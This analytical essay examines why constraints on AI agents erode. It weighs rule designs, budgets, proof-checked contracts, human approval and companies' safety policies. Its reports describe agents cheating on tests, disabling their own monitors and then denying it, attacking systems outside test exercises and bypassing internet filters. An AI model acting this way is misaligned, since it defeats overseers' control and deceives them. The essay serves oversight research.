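An agent can persist in this way without a hidden motive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on agents with several tasks, only some of which are measurable. A teacher whose pay depends on standardised test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, if developers can measure finished tasks more reliably than restraint, training may produce an agent that sacrifices restraint to finish tasks.

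In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi approves of helping models remember their instructions. He worries more about models that get around restrictions to complete a task when this is obviously not what the user wants.

A conflicting aim is harder to detect. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares an AI with such an aim to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. A trader who does this well looks just like an honest one with better results. OpenAI and Apollo trained versions of o3 to reason about a written policy against such behaviour before acting. Their rate of deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models may also have become better at recognising tests, and some serious failures remained.

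The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | If someone asks what the author meant | When violations should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The agent answers wrongly | As often when the wrong reading hinders the task as when it helps |
| Excess persistence | The agent usually answers correctly | When the rule blocks the task, and less often if the agent can stop and report a problem |
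| Conflicting aim | The agent can answer correctly, but may lie | When breaking the rule serves that aim, even if it doesn't help with the task |

Clearer wording is a poor way to tell a misunderstanding from a conflicting goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The drop could mean that the clearer instructions corrected a misunderstanding, but an agent that knowingly exploits a loophole will also stop when someone closes it. The experimenters gave the models in Choi and colleagues' card game a conflicting goal, and those models also obeyed rules with only one reading.

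Other details of the institute's test make a simple misunderstanding less likely. In runs chosen as especially likely to show the behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning. It often tried to ask the user for permission. Sometimes it went ahead after getting only automated replies, in some cases after recognising that they were automated. It also sometimes suspected that the environment was simulated, which might explain why it went ahead.

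Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop is a better test of whether pressure to finish makes it cheat. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human. On software projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Most of their cheating seems to have come from pressure to finish, although the instruction to flag errors may also have clarified the intended priorities. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so this remedy won't suit every model.

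A designer can test for a conflicting aim by keeping the instruction the same and varying what the agent would gain by misreading it. The software company might tell its agent to stop sending chat messages, then check which automatic notices the agent switches off. If it silences sales reports as readily as security alerts, it is probably reading the instruction too broadly. If it mainly silences alerts that reveal its own behaviour, and does so in jobs where those alerts cause no trouble, avoiding oversight is a much better explanation.

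OpenAI said it was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The published facts about the October cases don't settle the question. Both agents considered the safeguards, so they probably didn't forget them. The false denial in the second case is suspicious, but models also make false claims about ordinary work, such as checks they never ran.

### How far the third premise holds

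Premise 3 is that when a procedure doesn't cover a situation, a more capable agent's choices can depart from what the designer meant. The experiments and the October cases support this, and they show that departures also happen where a rule does apply. Pressure to finish a task is enough to cause them, even if the agent has no hidden aim.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that agents depart from their instructions more often as they become more capable. Larger models were better at finding alternative readings, and more capable models generally cheated more in Zhong and colleagues' tests. But the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, and Astra did far better than Sol in OpenAI's workplace test. More capable agents seem to find more readings of an instruction, while training has a large effect on which one they act on. Designers therefore have to test each new model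 to know whether it will respect the intent of a procedure.

A lower violation rate may still leave a designer with more violations. Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed tasks, or about 630 per million. If a company trusts a better-behaved agent with more than twice as many tasks, halving the rate won't reduce the number of serious violations.

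## Constraints that do not depend on foreseeing each case

Designers who can't predict how a new model will interpret their rules may still be able to control what it can reach. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do (its capability) from what its designer permits (its authorisation). A designer may know little about an agent's abilities or aims and still be able to withhold tools, payments and access to other systems. This suggests a reply to the claim that procedures erode, which is that designers don't have to list the dangers if they forbid everything they haven't explicitly permitted, or if they set limits that apply whatever the agent is doing.

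Suppose a bicycle maker puts an AI agent in charge of its purchasing. The agent asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and signs contracts. The company could give the agent a list of prohibitions or a list of permissions. It could set content-neutral limits, which restrict how much the agent does, whatever it is doing. It could also have a human decide any case the rules don't cover.

| Design | What the company must still know | How it fails | Useful work it blocks as the agent improves |
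|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions, such as "never pay in advance" | Every harmful kind of purchase | The agent finds a harmful purchase that no ban covers | Little |
| Permissions, such as 300 listed parts from 40 approved suppliers | Whether each listed purchase is safe whenever the agent might make it | Listed purchases do harm in unusual conditions or in combination | A growing share, because the agent finds good parts and suppliers that aren't on the list |
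| Content-neutral limits, such as $50,000 a month and a 14-day right to cancel | How much harm the agent can do within the limits | Some serious harm costs almost nothing | Large or binding deals, however good |
| Referral of unlisted cases to a purchasing manager | Enough to judge each proposal | She approves proposals she can't assess | Whatever is waiting for her decision |

### Lists of prohibitions and permissions

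A ban on paying in advance doesn't stop the agent from paying a "refundable deposit" of the full price. Arbital's story of the AI that moves from each banned drug to the nearest alternative illustrates the same weakness. Some bans are still worth having. A company that never wants to deal with firms under sanctions can ban such deals in one line without ruling out anything it wants to do.

A list of permissions blocks the deposit unless somebody has listed it, so whoever writes the list doesn't have to imagine strange actions. But Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that the writer must still consider every situation in which a permitted action could cause harm. It is easy to say that a self-driving car shouldn't crash, but much harder to identify all the situations in which braking, accelerating or steering would lead to a crash. Similarly, buying tyres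 from an approved supplier is sensible until the company decides to change its wheel size.

The list also becomes more restrictive as the agent improves. Suppose the agent finds ten good deals a month and the list covers eight of them. A better agent finds forty, but the list covers only twelve. The company gains four deals from the upgrade, but the share of good deals it has to turn down rises from 20% to 70%.

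The company can add permissions as the agent proves itself. In Tian's model, the prospect of wider permissions can also give an agent a reason to behave well now. But this makes the agent's record harder to judge, because an agent that wants more authority may behave well only until it gets it.

### Budgets, deadlines and the right to cancel

In late 2025, two agents in an AI research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026) use this case in *Agent Contracts* to argue that every agent should work under explicit limits on resources and time. Each contract specifies the agent's input, output, permitted tools, budgets and time limit, along with what counts as success and what ends the job. A separate program tracks usage and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. A $500 cap would have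 stopped the clarification loop at about that amount, even if nobody had foreseen it.

Ye and Tan tested the idea on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another testing it. They ran each problem twice, once with a contract that allowed up to three rounds and 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), and once without the contract, with up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate was 52.9% with the contract and 60.0% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss. In a separate test on 50 logic puzzles, success rose from 70% to 86% when the agent had more time and did more reasoning, so tight limits can block useful work.

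The program can't count tokens until a call to the model has finished, so a single call can exceed the budget. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The bicycle company can enforce a limit on orders more exactly, because it knows the price before it pays.

Budgets also survive delegation well. If an agent passes work to other agents, Ye and Tan require that

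R₁ + R₂ + … ≤ R,

where R is the first agent's budget and R₁, R₂ and so on are the budgets it hands out. A program can check this sum, whereas a worded rule may change each time one agent explains it to another. That happened in one of the October cases at OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Another agent had told the Astra agent never to disable the safety monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened this to "as appropriate", and both then took the phrase as permission to remove the monitor.

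A budget can't prevent harm that costs nothing to cause, such as revealing next year's bicycle to a supplier by email. A fixed limit on resources also loosens as agents become more efficient. If a new model can negotiate twice as many contracts for each dollar of computing, the company has to halve its computing budget to keep the number of contracts the same.

A rule that every action must be reversible requires more foresight than a budget does, because the company has to know what else will have changed by the time it wants to undo a step. Suppose an agent cancels the company's contract with a tyre supplier that would gladly sign again, and orders from a cheaper firm with a 14-day right to cancel. Each step looks reversible, but if the old supplier sells its spare capacity to someone else that week, cancelling the new order leaves the company with no tyres.

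### Permitted actions in combination

Suppose the purchasing manager must approve any order above $10,000. The agent could buy $45,000 worth of aluminium without approval by placing five orders for $9,000 each. A monthly limit on total spending would catch this, but it wouldn't catch an order for disc brakes followed by an order for wheels that can't take them. A list of approved products wouldn't catch that either if both products were on it. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match.

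A reviewer who checks each permission separately learns little about what the permitted actions can do in sequence. An agent with 20 permitted actions can carry out 3.2 million (20⁵) different sequences of five actions, and an agent with 30 can carry out 24.3 million. Nearly all of these sequences may be harmless or pointless, but a capable agent looks for the ones that achieve something. An agent that works for longer can also try longer sequences.

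OpenAI encountered a version of this problem in 2026, when it gave some of its staff a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access to a limited group.

A designer can state a condition that must always hold, such as "total spending this month is at most $50,000", instead of examining every sequence of steps. If the condition holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds after any number of steps in any order. The five aluminium orders then add $45,000 to the total, however the agent divides the purchase.

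### Proving that each step keeps the contract

Ciliberto and colleagues build a system on this principle. The parties write a contract in a formal language, with conditions that must hold at every moment. Before using a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that doing so will keep those conditions true, whatever happens in response. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

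Suppose the bicycle company has spent $41,000 of its $50,000 this month and the agent wants to order $8,500 of brake cable. If freight could cost up to $400, the total can't exceed $49,900, and the proof is simple. If freight could cost up to $600, the total might reach $50,100, so no valid proof exists and the order doesn't go through. The agent can still make any mixture of large and small payments, since the contract needs no limit on individual payments.

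The Airlock doesn't need to judge the agent's motives. In the travel example, the family's contract requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 and lets only the consulate receive the passport. A travel agency's AI agent first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, and the Airlock blocks the booking. Later, a fraudulent email persuades the agent to try to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too, without detecting the fraud.

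The proof that the conditions hold covers every possible agent, including a malicious one. It depends instead on assumptions about everything around the agent:

- Fidelity means that the records stay true to the world. If a supplier can add a surcharge that the system doesn't know about, the recorded total may be within budget when the real one isn't.
- Adequacy means that a world in which the contract's conditions hold is one the parties consider safe.
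- Isolation means that the agent can affect the protected system only through the Airlock.

Adequacy has a compact form. If w is the state of the world and s is the recorded state, then

(s describes w correctly) and (s satisfies the contract) ⟹ w is safe.

The wheels and brakes fail this test because the contract does not require them to fit each other. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". Even a proof of adequacy can use only the definition of "safe" that the parties wrote down, which may also be incomplete.

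Isolation becomes harder to guarantee as agents improve. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that OpenAI shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems, which amounts to admitting that its engineers may not find every way out.

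A contract like this can also block safe actions, because no general method can settle every such condition, and the agent may fail to find a proof in time even where one exists. A more capable agent should find more proofs, so the constraint should block less of its useful work. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems by computer but leave testing the system's usefulness in practice to future work.

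### Who decides what the rules leave open

Every rulebook leaves some decisions unsettled, and economists call the authority to make them a residual control right. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used the idea to explain why it matters who owns a business asset. Suppose a bicycle maker pays a workshop to paint its frames, and their contract doesn't mention weekends. If the workshop owns the paint line, it can charge extra for Saturday work, but if the bicycle maker owns the line, it can order the work done.

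Each side takes this into account before it invests. The workshop will put less effort into improving a paint line that the bicycle maker controls, because the bicycle maker could take much of the benefit. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the two earn most together when control goes to the party whose decisions the contract doesn't cover affect their joint profit more, so the best solution is sometimes to sell the business to the agent.

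Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare selling the firm to giving an AI system all of its owner's objectives, which nobody knows how to do. As a partial substitute, they suggest basing a system's reward on some of the wider results of its work. A system that labels photographs on a social network might also receive less reward when its labels lead to lost advertising or bad publicity. The bicycle maker could likewise have developers base its agent's training reward on late deliveries and customer complaints as well as prices.

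The four designs give the residual control right to different parties. Under a list of prohibitions, the agent decides everything the list leaves out. Under a list of permissions, the company has already ruled out anything not listed. A budget lets the agent decide until the money runs out. Referral leaves the decision to a human, who will know more when the case arises.

*Satisficing Contracts*, by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, explains why people might leave decisions open. In its model, thinking about a transaction takes time, so two parties can agree on today's business, leave a later transaction unspecified and name who will decide it. The bicycle maker may need electric motors next year, and it could record that its head of engineering will choose them. Since she can think about motors later, she has less reason to prolong the discussion now.

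Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find that parties with different interests tend to write more complete contracts, settling more in advance than would be best for them jointly. They may do this by adding detail or by adopting a cruder rule that covers more cases. A company that distrusts its agent might write fifty pages of rules about motors or ban them altogether. Either could be worse than naming the engineer to decide, provided she will be able to judge the motors when the time comes.

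### The right to decide and the power to decide

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied what happens when the person in charge may know too little to decide. Their 1997 model distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is the effective power to decide that comes from knowledge.

Suppose a manager and a human buyer need a new supplier. Some candidates would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose without research. The manager has probability p of finding out which candidates are good, and the buyer has probability q. If the manager knows, she picks her favourite. If only the buyer knows, she approves his choice, because it is better than keeping the present supplier. If neither knows, they make no change.

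The manager has the formal right to decide every time, but the buyer in effect chooses the supplier with probability (1 − p)q. A manager who can't assess any of the candidates has p = 0, so she signs every order and the buyer makes every choice. As purchases become harder to understand, p can fall towards zero without anyone changing the approval rule.

It might seem that the manager should learn as much as she can. But the buyer's research is wasted whenever she overrules him, so the more she knows, the less he has to gain from it. Suppose that getting his own choice is worth 0.8 to him and that his research costs him q²/2 on the same scale. He then chooses

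q = 0.8(1 − p).

Suppose her favourite supplier would save the company $10,000 and his would save it $9,000 on average. If she knows nothing, q is 0.8 and the expected saving is $7,200. If she has an even chance of finding the good suppliers, q falls to 0.4 and the expected saving is $6,800, even if her research costs nothing. With these numbers, she has to find the good suppliers more than 61% of the time before her knowledge makes up for his lost effort. Staying uninformed lets her credibly promise not to interfere.

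This applies less directly to an AI agent. A human buyer dislikes wasted work, but an AI agent will research less only if its training or instructions give it a reason to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the application as speculative and have in mind advanced systems that might resist human control. They add that such a system's behaviour would depend on what it believed the human knew and on how often humans had intervened before. If it expected an informed manager to overrule it, it would have a reason to tell her less.

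They also ask whether an agent's willingness to seek human input could reveal its aims. A badly aligned agent has more to lose from intervention, since the human's choice differs more from its own. But counting requests wouldn't work, because the purchasing agent could refer a hundred orders for printer paper, on which it and the manager agree, and treat the one contract she would reject as already covered by its permissions.

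Referral is most useful when the manager can test a proposal without repeating the agent's research. She might not know the best source of brake cable, but she can have a sample tested for strength. She has no comparable test for a ten-year supply contract, so her approval constrains the agent much less in that case.

### Safety cases for workloads

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced a plan to use them to control what its agents launch.

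OpenAI had monitored its agents but not always the jobs they launched. Help Net Security reports that the plan would require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* adds that the company would automatically stop any workload without a valid safety case.

This works like a list of permissions in which each entry needs a supporting argument. OpenAI wouldn't have to predict how an agent might come to launch an unmonitored job, because the job would stop regardless. A program can check that a safety case exists and that the monitor is running, but experts have to judge whether the monitor would recognise harmful behaviour. Reviewers who can't assess the argument are in the same position as the manager who signs every order.

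In guidelines for training models, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that new complexity at each level of AI capability makes them hard to bring up to the standards of aviation or nuclear power. A safety case that holds for one model may therefore fail for its successor, even if both do the same category of work. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or use. It accepted that the new requirements slow down releases.

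### Delegating within a limited context

A company can use an agent for some tasks without trusting it with everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows when a limited task is worth delegating. In one of its examples, a box holds a prize of −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. On her own she would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob would first learn one amount that isn't in the box. If he shared her aims, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But he values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than it is worth to her, with equal chances, so letting him decide would give her an average of about 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding for herself.

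In another example, Bob has the same knowledge and aims as Alice but can choose from two boxes that she can't reach. Delegating raises her average from about 0.67 to 1.9, so she would still gain if Bob kept 1 for himself.

The paper also considers the case where Bob's worst option is better for Alice than the best of her own. She should then delegate even if Bob will choose whatever is worst for her. The bicycle company could deliberately set up such a case. Suppose it currently pays $12 for a tyre, and five suppliers have offered the identical tyre for between $9 and $11. It lets the agent choose one of these suppliers and order exactly 1,000 tyres on fixed terms. Even an agent that wanted to harm the company could do no worse than choose the $11 tyre, which would still save the company $1,000.

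Greater capability doesn't weaken this constraint as long as the agent can only choose one of the five offers. If the company also lets it negotiate the terms or bring in a sixth supplier, the guarantee no longer holds, because the agent may gain a better option than any of the five but also a far worse one. Designers usually want a capable agent for this kind of open-ended work.

In between, the company can learn from experience. The paper suggests that a designer who delegates repeatedly can find out whether an agent does better than she would, though it recommends this mainly where the stakes are low. A few bad orders for printer paper cost little, while one bad ten-year contract may cost more than the company can afford.

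### Which gaps still need repair

Premise 1, that a procedure guides only the cases its terms cover, remains true, but a default of refusing or asking extends those terms to every case. More capability doesn't by itself take an agent outside rules with such a default. The argument for erosion therefore has to rely on the narrower claim that designers may not know which permissions are dangerous together, how much harm an agent can do within a budget, or which condition they forgot to include. This claim is convincing for an agent that negotiates its own contracts, but weak for one that picks from five offers for the same tyre.

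How much premise 4, that designers can't repair gaps fast enough, matters depends on what the agent can do before the repair. If the agent has a list of prohibitions, it can use a gap until somebody closes it. With a list of permissions, it can't use an unlisted supplier until somebody approves it, so a slow decision loses the company a saving but causes no new harm. Speed still matters when the agent already has permission for every step, because a later ban may not undo what it has done.

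Waiting can also create a backlog. If the agent proposes 30 new suppliers a week and the manager can properly assess 20, the queue grows by ten a week. After three months about 130 proposals are waiting, and she can clear them only by reading less carefully or by letting the agent approve more of them.

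## Why developers and users relax constraints

A purchasing manager with 130 proposals waiting may decide to let the agent approve the smaller ones itself. The rule is hers, and she loosens it because reviewing every proposal takes more time than she thinks it is worth. The agent hasn't misread the rule or found a gap in it.

Owners have three main reasons to relax a constraint. Rivals may be working faster without it, the work it blocks may become more valuable as the agent improves, or the people who approve the agent's requests may get tired of reading them. Each reason affects how the owner weighs the constraint's burdens against the losses it prevents.

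### Illustration: when a constraint stops paying

Suppose the software company makes its coding agent wait for an engineer's review before changing the payment system. The delay costs the company 5% of the value of the agent's output. By preventing failures, the review saves the company an expected $4m a year. It saves customers another $20m in losses that the company wouldn't have to pay for.

| Yearly value of the agent's output | Cost of the review | Company's own expected saving | Decision |
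|---|---|---|---|
| $60m | $3m | $4m | Keep the review |
| $100m | $5m | $4m | Drop it |
| $100m, if the company's own losses grow with output | $5m | $6.7m | Keep it |

The company keeps the review as long as

cV ≤ L,

where V is the value of the output, c is the share of it that the review costs, and L is the company's own expected saving. With c at 5% and L at $4m, the company changes its mind when output passes $80m. At $100m it gains $1m by dropping the review, while its customers lose $20m.

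In the last row, the agent's extra work puts more of the company's own money at risk. If L rises in proportion to output, L reaches $6.7m (4 × 100/60), and the review is worth keeping however large the output becomes. A more productive agent therefore gives its owner a reason to drop a constraint only if the output's value grows faster than the owner's liability for failures.

A court or legislature could change the decision by making the company pay part of its customers' losses. At $100m of output, a 5% share would be enough, because it adds $1m to the company's expected saving. At $200m the share would have to be 30%, if the other figures stayed the same.

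The three reasons for relaxing a constraint affect different parts of the formula. A better agent raises V, and it may also raise c, for example when a fixed list of suppliers blocks a growing share of good deals. Rivals add to the cost. If customers who dislike waiting take $1.5m of business to them, the review costs $4.5m even at $60m of output, and the company drops it. Tired reviewers catch fewer mistakes, which reduces L.

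The formula assumes that the owner knows L. A company that has never had a serious failure may greatly underestimate L, then raise its estimate sharply after the first one.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-documented case of an owner relaxing a constraint because of competitors concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The voluntary policy sets conditions for training and releasing new models. It constrains the company's executives and isn't a procedure for an agent to follow.

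Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy listed capabilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and assigned a set of safeguards to each. If a model needed the set called ASL-3 and Anthropic couldn't put it in place immediately, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the ASL-3 security standard.

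Under a footnote in the second version of its policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached one of these capabilities without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. This widened an exception in the 2023 policy, which Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, had applied only in an "extreme emergency".

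Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these rules on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to the second list on its own. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

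- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when a delay would hurt it most. Anthropic kept the freedom to pause in other cases, and made this explicit in April. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applies.

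The 2026 policy also added two kinds of publication. A roadmap sets out safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, a risk report explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. If the company's reasons depend heavily on risks that other developers are creating anyway, the board and an outside trust must approve the report.

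### The reasons, and when they applied

Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". When Anthropic loosened the constraint, it acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

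Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the change. First, the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, the US political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

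The old policy was also close to requiring more of Anthropic. If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was finding this ability increasingly hard to rule out in its models. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped both the threshold and the promise of a written case.

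Similarly, in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from many people getting access to one.

This timing would make sense if owners relax a rule once it becomes burdensome. It would also make sense if they discover the rule's faults when they try to apply it, since people learn little about a threshold that is years away. The dates alone don't establish which explanation is right.

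### Criticism and defence

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. The promise to pause had put Anthropic's reputation at stake, so releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would have caused an outcry. They doubt that admitting to high risk in a report will have the same effect. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may now use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken theirs.

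Other critics object that Anthropic broke its commitments. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe this. In a second post, Zvi argues that the policy ultimately rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment and urging him to hold the company to it.

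Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes that defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he thinks rigid commitments do harm when they rest on bad predictions, because staff try to satisfy the letter of a rule they find unreasonable and neglect more useful work. The next level of safeguards seemed to require protection from state-backed hackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models almost as severely. In practice, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon.

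He also thought the old rules put distorting pressure on risk assessment. As Williams and Freund explain, announcing that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to announce it. This is a serious objection to any constraint when the company bound by it also decides when it applies, but it is at least as good a reason to give that decision to someone else as to drop the constraint. The new policy only partly hands over the decision, because it requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

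Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the company hadn't lowered any of its existing safeguards. They think honesty about constraints is better than promises nobody will honour. They would still have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing especially capable models.

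### What the policy shows about agents' procedures

Anthropic's decision shows that a developer can loosen a constraint it had staked its reputation on. It is only indirect evidence about the procedures companies write for agents, because rivals affect decisions about those procedures differently.

If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause by Anthropic protects the world less. In the formula, the rival both raises the cost of the constraint and reduces its benefit. Rivals can raise the cost of the software company's review but can't reduce its benefit, because the review protects the payment system however careless other companies are. The review also costs much less than a pause, since it delays one change by hours, whereas a pause could delay a whole product by months.

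Customers can press for looser rules too. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over limits on the military use of its models when it revised its policy. The defence secretary had warned that the company could lose its contracts if it didn't accept new terms.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

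Users also control some constraints. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without asking, a share that was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

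Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99.9%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They seem to review one large decision more carefully than a long series of small ones, though a plan may also contain more to disagree with.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

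If the software company's expected saving of $4m depended on reviewers catching 17% of dangerous changes, a fall in the catch rate to 5% would reduce the saving to about $1.2m. The review would then cost more than it saved even at $60m of output, so an owner who noticed the decline would have a reason to drop the review.

The testers were working on a practice project, and people may take more care with their own. The study also measured repetition within a session, not months of experience. One engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, who often ran three or four sessions at once, had grown tired of clicking "approve" and let an automated system check all his coding work. But when the agent reviewed a colleague's code for him, he went back to checking its work himself. Unlike the company in the illustration, he kept the constraint where a mistake would affect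 other people, perhaps because his colleagues could easily complain.

### Replacing human approval

Anthropic launched that automated system, called auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for many Claude Code users in August. In October the company announced that auto mode would soon be the default in most of its other Claude apps. Before each action runs, a separate AI system called a classifier checks whether it is safe or risky. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, hard to undo or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

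The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

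All these figures come from Anthropic's explanation of why it changed its own product, which it had commercial reasons to do. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, and the agent can work longer without interruption. In tests Anthropic ran with Apollo Research, the classifier still missed 7% of deliberately malicious actions after improvements. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

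Auto mode adds a constraint for the many people who approved nearly every request or had switched the checks off, though it may relax one for someone who read every request carefully. While it is on, it sets aside users' broadest permission rules. An automated check also demands much less attention from its owner than reviewing requests by hand, so the owner is under less pressure to remove it as the agent's work becomes more valuable. But the check depends on the agent leaving it alone, which OpenAI's agents failed to do in October.

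### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers also tightened constraints in 2026, sometimes with significant delays to training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

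In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during faulty tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

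On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

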